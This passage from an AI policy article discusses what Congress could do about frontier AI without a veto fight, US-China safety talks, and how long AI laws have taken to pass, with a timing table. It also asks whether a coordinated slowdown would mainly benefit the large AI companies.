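Congress could still act without a direct fight over a veto. It could pass measures that both parties like, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft by the Chinese government. It could add money for AI testing to the annual defence bill, which a president can't easily reject. Senators could refuse to confirm officials who oppose all oversight. Committees could question company employees under oath about the models they are training and the test results they have not published.

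Hearings may be the most useful of these in the short term. They would give lawmakers the kind of information that Anthropic removed from METR's report, though they can't make a company slow down. Wiblin doesn't think such measures will be enough. He expects Congress to pass much stronger rules only after an incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face, and wants people to draft those rules before it happens.

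### Agreements between countries

American rules would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei therefore wants Washington to negotiate with Beijing on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and steps towards an incident hotline. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it would not commit either government to slowing down or let either inspect the other.

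On 28 September several heads of state issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies can't manage the risks alone, but he wanted governments to go further. He also says world leaders have called for an international institution to govern AI. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had already urged governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe.

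These statements matter more for the support they might give a future treaty than for their legal force. The Baruch Plan failed even though both superpowers said they wanted to control the bomb. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way if the country that is ahead wants inspections first and the country that is behind wants its rival to stop first.

### Whether a law can arrive in time

*Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published in Transformer, criticises the plan to start with transparency and add binding rules later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and California did not pass SB 53 until September 2025. The article argues that if a fairly mild law took almost three years, there is little reason to expect legislators to agree on stricter ones in less than one.

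Part of those three years passed before anyone had written a bill. California legislators began work on SB 1047 in February 2024, and after the governor vetoed it, they introduced a less strict bill, SB 53, in January 2025. The next table shows how long each law took from its first draft to the date its duties began, and when a federal law's duties would begin if Congress introduced a bill in January 2027 and moved at the same speed.

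| Law | First draft | Duties begin | Time taken | Same speed from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | January 2028 |
| SB 53, counting SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | December 2028 |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | November 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 months | May 2031 |

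If the forecasters who expect fully automated AI research in 2027 are right, even the fastest of these laws would come too late to govern its beginning. If automation comes at the end of 2028, a fast law would be just in time. If it comes decades from now, legislators would have time for several failed attempts. The fastest law in the table mainly required companies to disclose information, and a law that could stop a training run would probably face more opposition.

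Legislators could start with a short law that gives an agency access to the companies and the power to issue temporary orders, and leave the detailed standards until later. Congress has also moved much faster in a crisis. In October 2008 it passed the law that created the bank rescue fund, about two weeks after the Treasury proposed it. But a law written that quickly may contain serious mistakes.

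### Who gains from a slowdown

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is a fair objection to any company slowing down alone. If the most careful developer stops, it loses customers and influence, and the others continue. But Amodei admits that when Anthropic stays ahead, it also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's critics add that the company may not be careful enough for its lead to make anyone safer.

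Every leading company can say the same about its rivals. If they all believe it, none of them slows down, and the company with the weakest safeguards still determines how fast the others move. The argument therefore supports a common rule much better than it supports a race.

A common American rule could still help Chinese developers. If American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead, as Amodei believes, a joint delay of six weeks would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. American companies could stay ahead after a few such delays, but repeated ones would need Chinese cooperation or tighter controls on chips. The lead may be smaller than Amodei thinks. Yeni Safak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind closed ones.

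Rules may also protect the companies that ask for them. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, could afford government tests, embedded evaluators and waiting periods, but that these would be a much heavier burden for a smaller company trying to catch up. This is probably true of fixed costs such as evaluators and reports. But a waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own does, could have the opposite effect by delaying the leader and letting others close the gap.

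Lawmakers can reduce the advantage to large companies by funding evaluators through a charge on each company's computing power, so that the largest developers pay the most. They can also refuse to give companies legal protection in exchange for accepting the rules. Brakel warns against a liability shield, and Amodei agrees that following an AI law should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. If Anthropic's next draft bill includes this provision, it will be harder to argue that the company wants regulation mainly to protect itself.
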